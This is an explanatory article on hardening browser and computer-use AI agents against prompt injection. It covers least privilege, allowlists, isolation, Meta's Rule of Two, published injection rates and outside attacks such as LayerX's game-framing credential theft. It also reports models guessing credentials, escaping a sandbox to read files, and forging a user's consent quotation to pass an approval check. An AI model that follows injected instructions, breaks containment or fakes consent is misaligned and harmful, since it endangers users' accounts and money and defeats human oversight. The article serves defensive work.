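A deceived agent can misuse any account it can reach. The agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser clicks and types inside the user's browser, with the same context and data as the user, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An instruction it reads while comparing printer prices could therefore lead it to open the user's email.

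OpenAI offers a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. The company's security chief, quoted by Willison, recommends this mode for any task that doesn't require an account, and logged-in mode for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". Logged-out mode protects the user's accounts, but it rules out jobs like the wholesaler's, because entering a payment requires logging in.

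The wholesaler can instead apply least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The agent gets its own account in the payment system, which can draft payments but can't release them, change the supplier register or see the payroll. The agent also gets a mailbox that receives only invoices. If hijacked, it can't forward the clerk's correspondence or replace a supplier's bank details, though it can still draft a payment to a thief. The drawback is mostly administrative work, because someone has to set up and maintain the accounts, and the clerk has to handle by hand any job that needs more access.

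Permissions have to be set inside the payment system as well as at the login page. A valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out.

Removing saved passwords won't help if the remaining ones are easy to guess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that some computer-use training environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the behaviour spread to other environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

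### A restricted list of sites

A list of permitted sites stops a deceived agent from opening an attacker's page. The invoice agent needs only its mailbox and the payment system, so its list can be short. A pop-up like those in AdaptiveVPI could still get the agent to click, but the false sign-in page wouldn't load. The software has to check every address the browser contacts, including those it reaches through a redirect.

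An attacker can still misuse a permitted site, as the COBRA experiments showed. For example, an agent allowed to use webmail can send data to anyone.

For agents that need the wider web, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests allowing only addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that the agent has put together itself. A web address can carry data, so if an agent adds a customer's details to the end of a link and opens it, the site's owner receives them.

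The list will sometimes block legitimate work. The payment system's vendor may move its sign-in page to a new address, or a supplier may send a link to an invoice instead of attaching it. Someone then has to update the list or fetch the file. An agent that compares prices across hundreds of shops couldn't do its job with a short list.

### A separate browser profile or virtual machine

A separate browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and extensions, so an agent running in one can't use the accounts the clerk is logged in to. A virtual machine also keeps the agent away from the files and programs on the clerk's computer. The operator can restore a clean copy of the virtual machine after each job, which removes any malicious program the agent installed and any altered settings.

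A virtual machine costs money to run, and someone has to move files in and out of it. The agent also can no longer continue from a page the clerk has already opened.

Isolation does not protect systems outside the machine, since a payment entered from a virtual machine moves real money. The barrier can also have flaws. During outside testing before Fable 5.1's release, one of Anthropic's partners caught the model exploiting a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The wholesaler should still keep anything valuable off the computer that hosts the agent's virtual machine.

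### Blocked downloads and outgoing data

In AdaptiveVPI, a single click on a pop-up could start a download. The wholesaler can set the agent's browser to refuse all downloads except PDF attachments from the invoice mailbox. This keeps out malicious programs but not hostile text, which the PDFs may contain. Suppliers who send spreadsheets or compressed folders will need help from the clerk.

Blocking outgoing data limits theft. The invoice agent doesn't need to send email, upload files or post on websites, so the company can switch these off. The agent then can't answer a supplier who asks when a payment will arrive.

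A hijacked agent could leak confidential text by copying it into the payment reference, an easily overlooked field that whoever receives the money can read. Ordinary software should fill in that field from the purchase order instead of leaving it to the agent.

### Meta's Rule of Two and the invoice agent

Meta combined several of these limits into a simple rule in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

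- **A:** It processes untrusted input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three and can't be split into sessions that each start with an empty history, a person has to approve the agent's actions or some other reliable check has to validate them. Meta based the rule on a similar one for Google's Chromium browser project and on Willison's warning about the same combination.

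Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. The designer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, B by running it somewhere without real private data, or C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

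The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads documents from outsiders, works in the payment system and enters payments, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't run while the clerk checks only a sample of finished payments. The wholesaler has three ways to comply:

| Property removed | What changes | Does it work for the wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | The agent opens invoices only from known suppliers | No, because a criminal may control a known supplier's mailbox |
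| B, sensitive access | One session reads invoices and has no access to the payment system | Only if ordinary software checks the values before another session uses them |
| C, power to act | The agent drafts payments, and a person or a fixed check releases them | Yes, if the check can detect a false account number |

The second option resembles the privilege separation described in the previous section. A new session removes the attacker's influence only if nothing unverified carries over from the old one, so an account number copied from an invoice has to keep its untrusted label.

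The third option is the easiest, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's response. For the wholesaler, one false number in a draft payment would be enough for fraud, because the agent could still deceive the person who sends the payment even if it couldn't send the payment itself.

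An agent may also move from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems, then gains that access and permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. This would stop it from leaking internal data, but instructions it had picked up online could still distort what it tells the user. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

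### Safeguards that vendors build in

Vendors already include some of these limits in their products. OpenAI's agent has a logged-out mode and asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. ChatGPT asks users to approve certain links before it opens them, and it runs programs in a sandbox. Fortune (2025) describes Watch Mode, which is meant to keep users aware and in control while the Atlas agent works on sensitive sites. Google's Chrome has the filter for embedded frames mentioned earlier.

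Anthropic relies more on automatic checks. Its probes inspect what each tool returns, including pages the agent has read, and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines those probes with an action guard, a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, always runs the probes, but auto mode is optional.

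### Injection rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes injection rates by type of environment and number of attempts. Three of the tests in its Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, involved screens:

| Test | Attempts allowed | How the attack reached the model | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Screenshots or page text | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | 0% (auto mode) |
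| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Desktop interface | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios (probes) |
| Gray Swan benchmark, computer-use part | Up to 15 | Desktop interface | 4.1% chance of at least one success | Not tested |

In the browser test, a program in each environment checked whether the injection had worked. The security company Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that had worked in public competitions and are meant to cause serious harm, such as data theft or unintended payments. None of the three tests gives a separate rate for instructions in images. The browser test comes closest to including them, but it combines attacks seen in screenshots with attacks read from the page.

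The 2.64% average represents 29 successes in 1,100 attempts, and all 29 successes occurred in just ten scenarios. In those ten, 29% of attempts succeeded, while all 1,000 attempts in the other scenarios failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. The repetition formula therefore overstates the risk for most tasks and badly understates it for a few, and a deployer can't tell from the average which group its task belongs to.

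An older result reported by VentureBeat shows a similar pattern. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as a screen agent succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attack would have been practically certain to succeed within 50 attempts.

Most of the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's browser test were against an older model. This happens because an older model answers when Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity or biology block a request. Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks, so about 17% of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with under 1% for Fable 5.1 itself. A buyer should ask which other models may answer in place of the one it chose, and whether the published rates include them.

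The zero for auto mode is encouraging, but the attacks were fixed. Red-teamers developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the newer models without anyone adapting them to auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, zero failures in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.7%.

The computer-use test used an attacker optimised on the test scenarios. The attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, and the probes made no difference to that result. Anthropic considers the test harsher than real conditions, because real attackers seldom know the target so well and risk detection each time they try. But a stronger attacker could change the result. In coding tasks, Gray Swan's improved attacker raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9% to 57%, and every success came through the fallback model.

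A benchmark can also become harder between two system cards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the September card, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the same enlarged benchmark. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%.

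Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, so a company that buys Fable 5.2 should look up that model's figures.

### Outside tests in June and July 2026

In June 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack that had worked on six browser agents. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, lists them as ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. A web page presented the agent's task as a game in which the normal rules didn't apply. One step of the game redirected the agent to the user's code repository, where it copied login credentials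 and sent them to the attacker.

LayerX used a harmless file in place of real secrets. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that none of the agents recognised the theft as a violation of its rules. Neither article states how many attempts were made or whether the agents read the page from a screenshot or from its code.

LayerX is the only source for how the vendors responded. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX found that the attack still worked. Perplexity closed the report without making a change, and the other three companies didn't respond.

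The attack shows that one idea could defeat six products. It doesn't contradict the 0% for auto mode or show how the current products would behave, because LayerX had notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, months before Anthropic released the models in its September card. Limiting the agent's access would have stopped the attack whatever the model believed about the game, because an agent that isn't logged in to the repository has no credentials to copy. LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account.

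The second attack didn't need to deceive the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research from July in which Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could take control of Claude for Chrome. The other extension imitated a click by the user, and Claude's extension then ran one of its nine built-in tasks without checking that the click was real. An attacker could use those tasks to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

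Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because the agent then read the data silently. No injection test would have found the flaw, because the attack involved no hostile text. A separate browser profile with no other extensions would have prevented the attack.

### What a person needs to see before approving

Human approval can stop a harmful payment or message at the last moment, but only if the person can recognise that it is harmful. In RedTeamCUA, attacks on OpenAI's Operator succeeded about four times as often when the user dismissed every warning as when the user heeded the agent's checks. A real clerk would probably heed some warnings and dismiss others.

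Approving everything takes a lot of time. If the wholesaler processes 300 invoices a day and the clerk spends 20 seconds on each, approvals take an hour and 40 minutes. The clerk may also start approving requests by habit, because nearly all of them will be genuine. Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, but it does not estimate how often that happens. ITPro reports that OpenAI tells Atlas users to review all confirmation requests carefully, which is sound advice but hard to follow with 300 requests a day.

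Careful review is more realistic if the company asks the clerk to approve fewer payments. Ordinary software can release a payment if the account number matches the supplier register and the amount matches the purchase order. If 3% of invoices fail those checks, the clerk has nine to examine and time to look at each one properly.

The content of the request matters as much as the number of requests. A message such as "Pay the Polish supplier 4,180 euros?" would look correct even if the money were going to a thief. If the agent writes the message, an attacker who controls the agent can also control what the clerk reads. Ordinary software should therefore build the request from the payment that is about to leave, and show:

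- the full account number and the name of its holder, if the bank supplies one
- the number in the supplier register, with any difference marked
- the amount on the purchase order
- an image of the original invoice page.

The same principle applies to messages and links. For an email, the clerk needs to see the recipient's display name and full address, and a list of the attachments. For a link, the clerk needs to see the final address after any redirects, because the page's author can put any text on the button. After approval, the software should send exactly what the clerk saw and ask again if anything changes.

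The model must also be unable to give the approval itself. While monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed the user's explicit consent to delete something and passed the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and no attacker was involved. Putting the approval button in a separate program or on the clerk's phone would prevent this, as long as the agent can't operate it.

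The wholesaler can test whether its own staff approve payments out of habit. It can occasionally add a test payment with a wrong account number to the clerk's queue and record whether the clerk rejects it, with software that blocks the payment either way. A clerk who misses about one in seven such payments could still reject twenty in a row, so the tests have to continue for as long as the company relies on the clerk's approval.
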